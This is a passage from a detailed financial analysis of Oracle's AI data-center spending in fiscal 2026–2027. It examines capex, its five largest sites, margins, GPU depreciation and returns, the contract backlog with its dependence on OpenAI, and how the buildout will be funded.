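Both measures leave out capital expenditures that Oracle has not yet paid for, which totaled $5.3 billion at the end of May, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier. They also leave out rent, which Oracle pays on nearly all of its roughly 181 data center locations. Neither measure includes the chips that customers own, so the equipment going into Oracle's data centers in fiscal 2027 will probably cost more than $95 billion in total.

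Reported capex is the better measure of how much Oracle is building and how much depreciation will later reduce its profit. Oracle depreciates its servers over about six years, including those it bought with a customer's money, so $20 billion to $25 billion of equipment would add roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year to its costs. The net figure is better for estimating how much Oracle has to borrow or raise from shareholders in the coming year.

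### Compared with revenue and with rivals

Oracle forecast $90 billion of revenue for fiscal 2027 and planned at least that much capital spending.

| Share of revenue | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capex | 37% | 83% | 100% to 106% |
| Net cash outlay | 34% | 71% | about 78% |

The increase looks much smaller on the net measure, but more than three-quarters of revenue would still go into equipment before Oracle paid its staff, rent, interest or taxes. At the end of May 2026, all of Oracle's property, plant and equipment had a book value of $100 billion after depreciation, and the company planned to spend almost that much again in twelve months.

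Oracle's annual report says it expects capex to keep rising in fiscal 2027 and the following years. Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* projects capex of more than $100 billion by fiscal 2028 and $150 billion by fiscal 2030. That projection may be too high if capex peaks in fiscal 2027 and 2028, as Oracle has apparently told investors since. Deutsche Bank analyst Brad Zelnick attributed that guidance to the company on the September 2026 call, and Magouyrk did not dispute it. But Magouyrk said the business could keep growing with other people's capital, so construction could keep growing after Oracle's own capex peaks.

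In dollars, Oracle was still well behind the biggest builders of data centers, with a plan about half the size of Amazon's or Alphabet's. In their first forecasts for calendar 2026, made in January and February, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft, whose fiscal year ends in June, spent about $72 billion in the six months to December 2025.

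Oracle planned to spend far more relative to its revenue than Amazon, Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft. Its plan was 134% to 141% of its fiscal 2026 revenue, or 104% on the net measure. Amazon's forecast was less than 30% of its revenue in the previous year, Alphabet's about 45% and Meta's about 60%. Microsoft's spending in those six months was about 45% of its revenue.

These comparisons are rough because the companies use different accounting periods and definitions of capex. Microsoft's and Meta's figures include some lease costs, while Oracle's do not. Counting leases consistently would make Oracle's spending look even larger relative to its rivals'.

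## What does the spending build, and what does Oracle expect to earn on it?

Oracle spends most of its capital budget on chips, servers and networks, which it installs in data centers that other companies build and lease to it. It delivered more than 1.2 gigawatts of capacity in fiscal 2026, and Morningstar expects the fiscal 2027 spending to add nearly 3 gigawatts. Oracle puts the yearly return on a finished project in the "high 20s" percent, but more than half of that only recovers the cost of the equipment. The actual return is about 17% a year if the equipment earns steadily for six years, 12% if it lasts five and 5% if it lasts four.

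### What Oracle buys and what it leases

An AI data center is a large building where thousands of GPUs work on the same job. Each server holds several GPUs, along with ordinary processors and memory. Fast networks link the servers so that the GPUs spend little time waiting for one another's data. The building supplies electricity and cooling.

According to Moomoo, Magouyrk told analysts on the June call that, besides GPUs, cloud customers need general-purpose computing, storage, security, systems that control who can log in, and load balancers (which spread work across servers). Oracle supplies these other services even when the customer brings its own chips.

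| Part of the data center | How Oracle gets it | How Oracle pays |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and servers | Buys them, or installs the customer's | Capex, for those it buys |
| Networks and storage | Buys them | Capex |
| Land and buildings | Leases them | Rent, from the handover of the site |
| Power supply | Usually as part of the lease | Rent and electricity bills |

In July 2026 comments to New Mexico's regulators, Oracle (2026) called itself the "tenant" of the data center campus there. Oracle's leases will generally outlast the first set of chips, so it will have to refill the buildings or keep paying for empty space.

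Oracle depends on a small group of manufacturers for the equipment. It says in its annual report, under *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies*, that it has reduced both the number of manufacturers and the number of places where they build its hardware. That simplifies the supply chain, but a problem at one factory could delay several data centers.

Oracle charges no depreciation on equipment until it is installed and ready to use, so the $40.0 billion of construction in progress at the end of May 2026 had not yet affected profit. If it were all servers with a six-year life, opening the sites would add about $6.7 billion a year to depreciation, which was $7.6 billion in fiscal 2026. The real increase will be somewhat smaller because the $40.0 billion includes building work, which lasts longer.

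### How much capacity the money buys

Morningstar estimates that the fiscal 2027 spending will bring nearly 3 gigawatts of GPU capacity online and produce over $30 billion of yearly revenue once customers are using all of it. That works out to $30 billion to $32 billion of equipment and a little over $10 billion of yearly revenue per gigawatt, or about $32 of revenue a year for every $100 spent on equipment.

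Oracle spent $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026 and delivered a little over 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. Construction in progress rose by $23.5 billion during the year, so much of the money went into equipment that was not yet running. The remaining $32 billion or so comes to about $27 billion per gigawatt. This figure is rough, since some of the spending went to Oracle's ordinary cloud business, but it suggests that Morningstar's estimate is realistic.

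To meet Oracle's 2030 target, cloud infrastructure revenue would have to rise by $148 billion, from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $166 billion. At the estimated $32 of revenue for every $100 of equipment, that would take roughly $460 billion of equipment. Oracle itself would need to buy less than that, because some of the growth will come from databases and other services that need fewer GPUs, and customers will buy some of the chips themselves. If Oracle's capex peaks in fiscal 2027 and 2028, as the company has apparently told investors, customers will probably have to pay for a large part of the remaining equipment.

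### The five largest sites

In June, Magouyrk reported on Oracle's five largest sites. OpenAI and its partners announced all five in 2025 as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. The sizes below come from those announcements, except the New Mexico figure, which is the maximum capacity of the planned power plant.

| Site | Size | Oracle signed | First delivery | Progress in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
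| Abilene, Texas | About 1.2 GW | – | Already under way | 42% delivered |
| Shackelford County, Texas | About 1.4 GW | August 2025 | First half of 2027 | 115 megawatts of power available, over a month early |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells | September 2025 | First half of 2027 | Under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Nearly 1 GW | September 2025 | Second half of 2027 | Under construction |
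| Saline, Michigan | More than 1 GW | October 2025 | Second half of 2027 | Core network ahead of schedule, due by the end of 2026 |

Abilene was the only one of the five already earning revenue. Magouyrk expected to deliver another 35% of Abilene's capacity within 90 days and the rest in the following quarter. The 35% would be about 420 megawatts, more than 40% of the capacity Oracle planned to deliver to customers in the quarter to August 2026.

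The other four sites will add little revenue before fiscal 2027 ends in May 2027. Shackelford and New Mexico could contribute for five months at most, and Michigan and Wisconsin won't contribute at all. Oracle will still have to buy some of their equipment during the year, so even without delays, part of the fiscal 2027 spending will produce no revenue until fiscal 2028.

Morningstar says Oracle's data centers generally begin service within 18 months of the contract. The newest large sites are slower. Oracle's own dates imply 21 to 26 months for Michigan and 22 to 27 months for Wisconsin. Shackelford and New Mexico would meet the 18-month standard only if they opened near the start of 2027. Morningstar also describes the biggest projects as on or ahead of schedule, which can still be true because it is comparing them with Oracle's schedule.

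The Michigan and Wisconsin campuses are to get their power from the local utilities, DTE Energy and We Energies. A campus of about a gigawatt uses as much electricity as a large power station produces, so a utility may need new generating plants and transmission lines to serve it. State regulators decide whether utilities can build them and how much of the cost households will pay. Oracle can finish installing its servers on time and still have to wait for electricity from the grid. Magouyrk mentioned no such problem at either site in June.

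### New Mexico's power plant and its permit

The New Mexico campus, called Project Jupiter, is designed to generate its own electricity to avoid waiting for a grid connection. In April 2026, Oracle and the site's developer, BorderPlex Digital Assets, announced that fuel cells from Bloom Energy would power the whole campus, replacing the gas turbines and diesel generators in the earlier plan (Oracle, 2026). A fuel cell produces electricity through a chemical reaction instead of by burning fuel.

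The fuel cells will run on natural gas from a pipeline and need an air quality permit from the state. The permit would allow the project to emit more greenhouse gases each year than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026).

The fuel cells, which Magouyrk called "clean" in June, emit much less local air pollution than diesel generators do but still produce carbon dioxide. Willis (2026), in *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits*, put the potential emissions at 8.8 million tons a year. If all 2.45 gigawatts ran continuously, that would be about 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, similar to an efficient gas-fired power station. Oracle has also proposed investing in renewable energy, but Willis reported that the new supply may not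 power the campus directly and that county commissioners doubted it would reduce emissions there.

The state Environment Department scheduled a public hearing on the permit for 19 October, and *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request* (Bowling, 2026) gave 23 November as the deadline for the state's decision. New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the case in August, before the gas pipeline had been approved, and then refused the developers' request to resume part of it. On 17 September the court unanimously lifted the pause and rejected an environmental group's challenge, according to *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026).

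By mid-October, crews were working on the data center and its cooling equipment, but the developers had not started building the power plant. They were waiting for the permit, according to Gentin (2026) in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*. The state had still not decided by the end of the month. Neither the department nor the hearing officer would say officially whether the timetable could be met, and Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called it unrealistic.

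In New Mexico, Oracle's fuel cells avoid the wait for turbines or a grid connection, but the project still needs a pipeline and a permit. Morningstar was therefore too optimistic about this site when it wrote in June that the Bloom partnership effectively removed power supply as a near-term bottleneck. Delivery in the first half of 2027 is still possible if the state approves the permit and the power plant is built in stages. Delivery early in that period looks unlikely because construction of the plant had not begun by mid-October.

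A delay would cost Oracle more in lost revenue than in immediate expenses, because Oracle starts paying rent and buys most of the equipment at or near the end of construction. At Morningstar's figure for revenue per gigawatt, a full campus of 2.45 gigawatts would bring in about $2 billion a month. That is an upper limit, because some of the power will go to cooling and some fuel cells may be spares. Oracle could send chips meant for New Mexico to another site if it had space and power for them.

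### Why gross margin falls while data centers fill up

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for cloud infrastructure are mainly depreciation, rent, electricity and staff. Oracle's gross margin fell by about five percentage points in fiscal 2026. Maxson expected a further fall in fiscal 2027, which she attributed to the time new data centers take to reach their full revenue and a change in the mix of what Oracle sells.

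Oracle records rent for a site from the start of the lease, but revenue grows only as it hands over capacity to customers. Oracle can therefore record the full rent on a half-full building while earning only half the revenue it would earn when full.

This effect fades as a site fills up. Maxson expected infrastructure margins to improve rapidly once data centers were earning their full contracted revenue. But company-wide margins may not improve for years if Oracle keeps opening larger sites, because a company that doubles its capacity every year always has many data centers that are only partly full.

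The change in revenue mix will have a lasting effect on Oracle's margin. Magouyrk repeated in June that Oracle expects a margin of 30% to 40% on AI infrastructure, and software earns far more than that. If cloud infrastructure earned a gross margin of 35% and everything else earned 75%, Oracle's overall margin would be about 64% in fiscal 2026, when infrastructure was 27% of revenue. It would fall to about 45% under the plan for fiscal 2030, which has infrastructure at 74% of revenue, even if every data center were full. The 75% is illustrative, but any realistic figure gives a large drop.

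Oracle would earn more total profit even at a lower margin, because 45% of $225 billion is more than twice 64% of $67 billion. Magouyrk made a similar point when he said that Oracle's older businesses had kept increasing their total margin in dollars. The spending is worthwhile for investors only if the extra profit is large enough for the capital needed to earn it.

### Is 30% to 40% realistic?

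Morningstar estimates that a gigawatt of capacity would need about $31 billion of equipment and bring in a little over $10 billion of revenue a year. Depreciating the equipment over six years would cost about $5.2 billion a year. Meeting the 35% margin target would require $3.5 billion of annual profit, leaving around $1.4 billion a year for rent, electricity, staff and all other costs.

Electricity for a gigawatt of constant demand costs about $440 million a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour, so Oracle would have less than $1 billion left for rent, staff and repairs. At a 30% margin it would have about $500 million more. The target looks achievable if revenue is well over $10 billion per gigawatt or if the margin ends up near the bottom of the range. Oracle has not published figures for a single finished data center, so outsiders cannot check the target directly.

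Magouyrk also said that contracts with prepayments or customer-owned hardware had "no degradation in margin" compared with Oracle's other contracts. But Oracle's revenue is much smaller when a customer brings its own chips, because Oracle can't charge for them. At a 35% margin, revenue of $10 billion yields a profit of $3.5 billion, and revenue of $3 billion yields about $1 billion. The smaller profit could still be better for shareholders, because Oracle would need much less capital to earn it.

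### The return in the "high 20s"

Zelnick, the Deutsche Bank analyst, asked Maxson how investors should judge Oracle's returns while it was spending so heavily. She answered that a large project's return on invested capital would be "in the high 20s" once its revenue had reached the full level. She called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and gave the formula:

Return = (after-tax operating profit + depreciation) ÷ gross investment

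Gross investment is the project's total capex before depreciation. The usual version of return on invested capital divides after-tax operating profit by the capital invested. It does not add back depreciation, because a company has to recover what it spent before it has made any profit.

At a 28% return, $100 of equipment that lasts six years would bring Oracle $28 a year after tax. Of that, $16.70 would cover depreciation, which is one-sixth of the purchase price, and the other $11.30 would be profit, about 11% of the original investment. Maxson's measure is therefore a cash yield, the cash a project brings in each year as a share of what the equipment cost.

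The 11% somewhat understates the return, though, because Oracle recovers its money gradually and has only about half of the $100 invested on average. Measured against that average, the profit is about 23% a year.

Maxson's "high 20s" figure is plausible given Oracle's margin target, but it requires results at or above the top of Oracle's range. With $32 of revenue for every $100 of equipment, a margin of 30% to 40% gives $9.70 to $13 of profit before tax. Subtracting 20% for tax and adding back $16.70 of depreciation gives a cash yield of 24% to 27%. To reach 28%, Oracle would need a margin of 40% and about $35 of revenue.

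The formula subtracts rent on the leased buildings from operating profit but does not count the buildings' value as part of the investment. This makes the percentage higher than it would be if Oracle owned the buildings. The calculation is also for single projects, so it probably leaves out costs shared across the company, such as research and central administration.

### The return over the life of the equipment

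A cash yield is hard to judge without knowing how long it will last. An investor who puts in $100 and receives $28 a year does very well if the payments last twenty years, but loses money if they stop after three. The internal rate of return accounts for this. It is the yearly interest rate at which all the future payments are together worth what the investor paid at the start. If a bank lent $100 and was repaid $28 a year for six years, its internal rate of return would be the interest rate on the loan.

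The table assumes that Oracle pays $100 on the first day, receives an equal after-tax amount at the end of each year, and gets nothing for the equipment at the end of its life. It leaves out interest on Oracle's debt. The table uses a range of 27% to 29% for "high 20s".

| Life of the equipment | Total received at 28% | Return at 27% | Return at 28% | Return at 29% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $112 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
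| Five years | $140 | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Six years | $168 | 16% | 17% | 19% |

Oracle gets its money back after about three years and seven months, so all of the profit comes after that. A change in how long the equipment lasts therefore matters much more than a small change in the yearly yield. A 17% return would comfortably exceed Oracle's cost of borrowing, while a 5% return would barely cover the interest and leave nothing to compensate shareholders for the risk.

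Maxson pointed out that the equipment might last longer than expected, in which case Oracle would not need to replace it so soon. With a life of eight years, the return would rise to about 22%. That gain of five percentage points from two extra years is smaller than the twelve-point drop Oracle would see if the equipment lasted two years less than expected.

Slow openings also reduce the return, because Maxson's figure applies only after revenue has reached its full level. If a project with a six-year life earned half the normal amount in its first year, its return would fall from 17% to 13%. Delays matter even when the customer is still willing to pay, because the chips age even while the data center has no power.

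Prepayments, by contrast, raise the internal rate of return because Oracle receives the cash early. When customers own the chips, Oracle invests so little that the percentage return is even higher, according to Maxson.

### What life does Oracle assume?

Oracle depreciates its property and equipment in equal yearly amounts over one to 40 years. The accounting policies in its annual report give no separate figure for servers or GPUs, so they don't confirm the six years usually assumed for its servers.

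The assumed depreciation period has a large effect on reported profit. On Morningstar's figures, depreciation over six years takes up about half of a project's revenue. If Oracle used five years instead, a 30–40% margin would fall to 20–30%, and with four years it would fall to 4–14%. The period does not affect the cash Oracle receives, but too long a period would overstate early profits and leave Oracle to write off the remaining value later.

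Oracle reported no significant impairments of property in the three fiscal years to May 2026. But most of its AI equipment was still new, so that record is limited evidence of whether it will need write-offs later.

### How long do the chips keep earning?

GPUs could have a short useful life even if they don't break down. New GPUs do more work for each unit of electricity, and power is scarce, so at some point an operator can earn more by giving an old chip's power and space to a new one. The supply of GPUs is also growing, which could push down the rent for older models.

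The investor Michael Burry made this argument about Oracle and other large cloud companies in November 2025, saying that chips with a product cycle of two to three years did not justify the longer lives these companies used in their accounts. He was right that companies have an incentive to choose long lives, which raise reported profit. But the release of a new chip does not make the previous one worthless, and customers can move older chips to less demanding work, such as running small AI models. Amazon took a more moderate step in 2025, when it cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the faster development of AI.

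A fall in rents can lower the return as much as retiring the chips early. If Oracle received $28 a year for four years and then had to halve its prices for the last two, its yearly cash after tax would fall to about $15. The return over six years would be about 12%, the same as if the chips had earned full price for five years and then stopped earning.

Oracle's evidence for a longer life is that customers keep using its GPUs. Magouyrk said in June that Oracle's global GPU utilization rate was 97.5%. He did not define the rate, but he used it to show that few chips were idle, so it most likely measures the share that customers are renting. If so, demand was very strong. But most of those chips were fairly new, and the rate does not measure the price customers paid to rent them.

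The renewal figures are more useful because they cover customers who were free to leave. In the quarter to May 2026, 59 customers had contracts up for renewal, covering about 30,500 GPUs. Of those customers, 49% renewed, and together they kept 92% of the GPUs. A second transcript, *Oracle Q4 FY26 Earnings Call*, gives 35,000 GPUs instead of 30,500 but otherwise matches the first.

So about 29 customers stayed and 30 left. On the lower count, those who stayed kept an average of nearly 1,000 GPUs, while those who left gave up an average of about 80. Small users were much more likely to leave than large ones, which were evidently satisfied or had no alternative. Magouyrk said Oracle had sold most of the returned GPUs to other customers within the same quarter. Morningstar wrote that Oracle had sold all of the remaining 8% to new customers within 90 days.

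These renewals covered only a small part of Oracle's GPUs. A modern AI chip needs roughly two to three kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so the 1.2 gigawatts delivered in fiscal 2026 would power 400,000 to 600,000 chips. The GPUs up for renewal were less than a tenth of that. Oracle did not say how old they were, but its GPU business was much smaller a few years ago, so many were probably less than four years old. Their renewal therefore shows little about demand in the fifth and sixth years.

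Judging whether old chips hold their value also requires knowing the renewal price, since a customer might renew because Oracle has cut the rent. Renewals in September 2026 reportedly carried a price premium of about 20%. If that premium is over the customers' previous prices and applies to chips several years old, it is the best evidence so far against a rapid loss of value, because it would mean that scarcity was raising prices more than age was lowering them. The premium is much weaker evidence if it covers only a few contracts or compares renewals with some other price.

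Today's shortage could be over by about 2031, when the chips Oracle buys in fiscal 2027 will reach their fifth year. Magouyrk said that demand was still far higher than supply, but he also expected more companies to enter the market. He wanted Oracle to become efficient enough to offer lower prices and still earn higher margins. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a four-year life is too pessimistic, but it doesn't show whether five or six years is more likely, so a return of 12% to 17% is a reasonable estimate for a project that opens on time.

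Long contracts reduce this risk. If a customer has agreed to a fixed price for the whole life of the equipment, Oracle does not lose money when rents fall elsewhere, but it does depend on that customer to pay. Oracle says in its accounting policies that the returns on these investments depend on demand and on whether its key customers can meet their obligations. If they cannot, Oracle may have to write down the equipment.

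## Who has promised to pay for the capacity, and how firm are the promises?

At the end of May 2026, Oracle had signed contracts for $638 billion of services it had not yet delivered. Customers had paid in advance for only about 2% of that. OpenAI probably accounts for around half of the total. Its contract averages $60 billion a year, more than its revenue in late 2026, so it can pay in full only if it keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding it.

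### How the backlog reached $638 billion

Oracle's backlog grew 363% in fiscal 2026. Almost two-thirds of the increase came in a single quarter. Small differences in the table are due to rounding.

| End of | Backlog | Change over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $138 billion | – |
| August 2025 | $455 billion | up $317 billion |
| November 2025 | $523 billion | up $68 billion |
| February 2026 | $553 billion | up $29 billion |
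| May 2026 | $638 billion | up $85 billion |
| August 2026 | $664 billion | up $26 billion |

Oracle said four contracts with three customers caused the jump in its backlog in the quarter ending August 2025. If those contracts supplied nearly all of the increase, the three customers accounted for about half of the backlog in May 2026.

Oracle's backlog grew by $85 billion in the May quarter. The backlog shrinks as Oracle delivers services and records the revenue, which was $19.2 billion that quarter, so Oracle needed $85 billion to $104 billion of new contracts and renewals to produce that increase. Magouyrk said on the June call that Oracle signed $67 billion of AI infrastructure contracts in the quarter. Those were roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the total, and the rest came from Oracle's other businesses, which usually sign the most contracts in the last quarter of the fiscal year.

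### When the backlog becomes revenue

Oracle's annual report includes a schedule for the backlog. The table compares that schedule with the company's revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 and its October 2025 targets for later years.

| Period | Share of backlog | Amount | Oracle's revenue plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 | 12% | $77 billion | $90 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 and 2029 | 34% | $217 billion | $315 billion |
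| Fiscal 2030 and 2031 | 34% | $217 billion | $225 billion for fiscal 2030 alone |
| After May 2031 | 20% | $128 billion | – |

Signed contracts covered about 85% of the fiscal 2027 forecast, leaving a $13 billion gap. Oracle's older businesses could fill most or all of it. New software licenses brought in about $4.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and Oracle usually records that revenue at once, so it never enters the backlog.

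Software support brought in another $19.8 billion, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. Support contracts generally last a year. If customers renew as usual and renewals fall evenly through the year, about $10 billion of fiscal 2027 support revenue will come from contracts that customers had not yet renewed as of May. Oracle can therefore reach $90 billion without winning many new cloud customers, but it has to open its data centers on time.

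The contracts also cover 69% of planned revenue for fiscal 2028 and 2029. If the $217 billion contracted for fiscal 2030 and 2031 splits evenly between the two years, the contracts cover slightly less than half of Oracle's fiscal 2030 target. Oracle needs to sign more contracts to meet that target, but it has several years to do so.

By the end of August 2026, Oracle's backlog had grown, and the company expected to turn 13% of it into revenue within a year (Mark 2026, *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*). That is about $86 billion, up from $77 billion three months earlier.

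### Three ways to pay for the chips

In the traditional arrangement, Oracle raises the money for the chips and buys them, then recovers what it spent as the customer pays for the service over the life of the contract.

When a customer prepays for the GPUs, Oracle later collects only the rest of the contract price. Oracle counts these GPUs in its own capital expenditures, which indicates that it owns them.

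Under bring-your-own-hardware terms, Oracle charges for operating the customer's chips and for space, power and other cloud services.

| | Oracle funds the hardware | Customer prepays | Customer brings its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the chips at the start | Oracle | Customer | Customer |
| Who owns the chips | Oracle | Oracle | Customer |
| What Oracle loses if the customer stops paying | Future revenue, and any chip costs it can't recover from a new customer | Future revenue | Future revenue from operating the chips |
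| Who bears a fall in the chips' value after the contract | Oracle | Oracle, though the customer has paid for them | Customer |
| Who pays for an empty building | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle |

Under all three forms, a fall in demand for AI hurts the customer first, because the customer still owes Oracle the contract price. It then hurts Oracle if the customer can't pay or when the contract ends.

Oracle remains responsible for the data center in every case. Oracle says in its annual report that the length and pricing of its data center leases typically do not match those of its customer contracts. It warns that it may be unable to find another use for the space on acceptable terms if customers leave.

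### What the $75 billion covers

In its June results release, Oracle (2026) put the "prepaid and customer supplied hardware portions" of its large AI contracts at $75 billion. On the earnings call, Magouyrk used the same figure for the contracts as a whole. Hardware is only part of a contract, which also covers power, networking and operations.

Kirk Materne, an Evercore ISI analyst, treated the $75 billion as about 12% of the backlog. That comparison is valid only if the $75 billion is a contract value. Chips that a customer buys and keeps never become Oracle's revenue, so their cost should not be in the backlog.

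Magouyrk's description fits the other figures better. Oracle signed $67 billion of AI contracts in the May quarter, and its backlog rose by $29 billion in the quarter before. Oracle said most of the growth in both quarters came from contracts with prepaid or customer-supplied chips, and $75 billion would be 78% of the combined $96 billion. But Oracle hasn't published a breakdown that would confirm this.

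Oracle also hasn't said how much of the $75 billion is prepaid. By the end of May, it had received $4.6 billion of the long-term prepayments that it deducts from its capital spending. Much of the protection still depended on customers sending money or chips later.

The other 88% of the backlog includes software support and cloud applications, which need little new equipment. It also includes the huge AI contracts from 2025, for which Oracle has to fund most of the hardware itself.

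New contracts are moving away from that model. In September, Oracle (2026) said it had signed more than $30 billion of additional AI contracts without increasing the capital it planned to raise. Magouyrk had told analysts in June that he couldn't predict the future mix. He said new AI chip suppliers were helping customers find ways to obtain chips, and that some customers valued Oracle's ability to build and run data centers more than its financing.

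### When customers pay for rising costs

Oracle's fixed prices apply to capacity already running and to capacity for which it has locked in every cost, including space, power and staff, according to *Oracle Q4 FY26 Earnings Call*. Its other contracts pass cost increases on to the customer.

Suppose the equipment for a one-gigawatt data center costs $31 billion and the customer pays $10 billion a year. A 10% rise in equipment prices would cost Oracle $3.1 billion. Recovering that over six years would add about $520 million a year to the customer's bill, or 5%, before any financing costs.

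Passing on costs protects Oracle's margin only if the customer can afford the higher bill. It is least useful with a customer that is losing money, because each increase makes default a little more likely.

Oracle warns in its annual report, however, that higher energy costs can reduce its margins, particularly where it has agreed to a fixed price, and that it may not be able to pass on all increases in hardware production costs. Companies write such warnings cautiously, so these warnings don't contradict Magouyrk's claim that Oracle has robust protections. But Oracle doesn't disclose how much of the backlog has fixed prices, so outsiders can't measure how much cost risk it still carries.

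### How much of the backlog is OpenAI?

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). The contract would be 47% of the May backlog if Oracle had not yet delivered any of what OpenAI ordered.

Bank of America's analysts estimated that OpenAI accounted for more than half of the backlog, according to Tech Jack Solutions. That would require OpenAI to have committed at least $19 billion beyond the $300 billion. Oracle has not confirmed the estimate, but the estimate is consistent with its statement that three customers were behind the jump in August 2025.

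In June 2025, Oracle disclosed a cloud agreement that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year starting in fiscal 2028, but its filings don't name the customer. The customer is probably OpenAI, since few other companies could have needed so much capacity. The newsletter capefearadvisors searched Oracle's filings and found no breakdown of the backlog by named customer.

US accounting rules require companies to disclose customers that provide at least 10% of revenue, but have no similar rule for backlog. Oracle had no such customer in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI provided less than $6.7 billion of its revenue that year. If the $30 billion contract is OpenAI's, its payments will have to more than quadruple by fiscal 2028. Its payment record with Oracle so far is little evidence of whether it can pay bills of that size.

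### Can OpenAI afford it?

The table compares the contract with OpenAI's finances in late 2026. The loss figure is the $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss that The Next Web reported for the third quarter, multiplied by four. The last row assumes that payments start at $30 billion and rise by the same amount each year until they total $300 billion.

| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue at its late-2026 rate | about $50 billion |
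| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at its third-quarter rate | about $44 billion |
| Payments to Oracle from fiscal 2028 | more than $30 billion |
| Average payment over five years | $60 billion |
| Payment in the fifth year if payments rise evenly | $90 billion |

The $50 billion revenue figure comes from Mark, who noted that investors had been using $70 billion. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted sales through OpenAI's partners in full. With the lower figure, the average payment to Oracle is 120% of revenue rather than 86%.

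OpenAI also has to pay staff and other suppliers. If it could spend half its revenue on Oracle's data centers, it would need an average of $120 billion a year to cover the contract, and $180 billion in the fifth year if payments rise evenly. Those would be large increases, but OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion was almost three times the figure a year earlier. One more year of growth at that pace would take revenue to nearly $120 billion a year.

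OpenAI's revenue growth may already have slowed. Fortune reported in December that its annualized revenue had been roughly flat for two months, although the company said it was growing rapidly. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but OpenAI would struggle to meet the contract if growth paused for long.

Some of Oracle's capacity will replace computing that OpenAI already buys, so adding the Oracle payments to OpenAI's current losses would overstate the problem. OpenAI could plausibly pay Oracle in full, but that depends on several more years of fast growth or on investors continuing to cover large losses.

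### Can Oracle find other customers?

Magouyrk answered in June that AI would have many winners and Oracle wanted all of them as customers. He said four customers had each signed for more than $8 billion in the May quarter. Futuriom's *Oracle Shocks Wall Street* (2025) quoted Catz naming the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD among Oracle's AI customers.

The four contracts show that Oracle can sell AI capacity to several large buyers, but not that the business is evenly spread. The contracts were worth at least $32 billion of the quarter's $67 billion. If three customers signed for just over $8 billion each, the fourth could have signed for as much as $43 billion. Even if none of the $67 billion came from OpenAI, the new business would have reduced OpenAI's share of the backlog by only about five or six percentage points.

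Oracle can also move capacity from one customer to another. Magouyrk said it does this continually, and it quickly resold most of the GPUs that customers gave up in the May quarter. But customers gave up only about 2,400 to 2,800 GPUs, depending on which transcript of the call is right. A one-gigawatt campus holds roughly 330,000 to 500,000, so finding a new customer for a whole campus would be a very different task.

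The outcome would depend on why OpenAI had stopped paying. If it had lost business to a competitor, the competitor would need more computing power and might want to take over the data centers. If demand for AI had fallen overall, Oracle's other large customers would probably be cutting back too. At a 35% margin, Oracle would make no profit on a reassigned data center if the new customer paid 35% less.

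On 20 November 2026, Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, though it did not identify any (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The statement concerned Oracle's ability to build the data centers and did not address OpenAI's ability to pay for them. Oracle also said that the Abilene campus was nearly complete and had already been used to train a model called Astra-6, so at least part of the capacity was in use.

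### Cancellation and default

Oracle does not disclose cancellation terms or termination fees for its large AI contracts in the annual report's revenue note or its risk factors on data center capacity. It says its sales arrangements generally do not include a general right of return, but customers without that right might still be able to end a contract early.

Accounting rules give some assurance that the commitments in Oracle's backlog are firm. Oracle can include only enforceable commitments, so it must leave out any period for which the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. It must also judge that the customer will probably pay, though that judgment can turn out to be wrong.

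Oracle says some customers may have a lot of debt, and that its credit checks and prepayments cannot remove the risk that they won't pay. It generally does not require collateral for unpaid bills. If a key customer failed, Oracle could still owe money for data center space, equipment and financing without receiving the revenue it expected.

Advance payments cover little of this risk. At the end of May, Oracle held $15.4 billion of deferred revenue, mostly money customers had paid for services it had yet to deliver. Some of that was for software support, so the amount prepaid for AI contracts was smaller.

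Customers' commitments also depend on Oracle delivering the capacity as promised. The company warns that late component deliveries could expose it to penalties or other remedies under its contracts. It does not say whether a long delay would let a customer cancel, which matters because four of its five largest sites were still under construction in June.

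## Where will the cash come from?

Oracle's June plan for fiscal 2027 required about $84 billion of cash. The company expected to raise about $40 billion from investors and cover the rest from its operations and the $31.3 billion it already held. These sources were enough for the year even if operating cash flow did not grow. But raising money became more expensive. In November 2026, Oracle sold bonds paying 7% to 8.65%, about 2.4 percentage points more than in February. It also sold new shares at $116, compared with a market price of $201 before the June results.

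### Sources and uses of cash

The fiscal 2026 figures below come from Oracle's June release and its annual report. The fiscal 2027 column combines Oracle's forecasts with the assumptions that operating cash flow before customer prepayments stays the same and that Oracle sells no more investments.

| In billions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 (actual) | Fiscal 2027 (June plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Net cash outlay for equipment | 47.7 | about 70 |
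| Dividends | 5.8 | about 6.3 |
| Debt repaid or due | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| **Total uses** | **59.4** | **83.5** |
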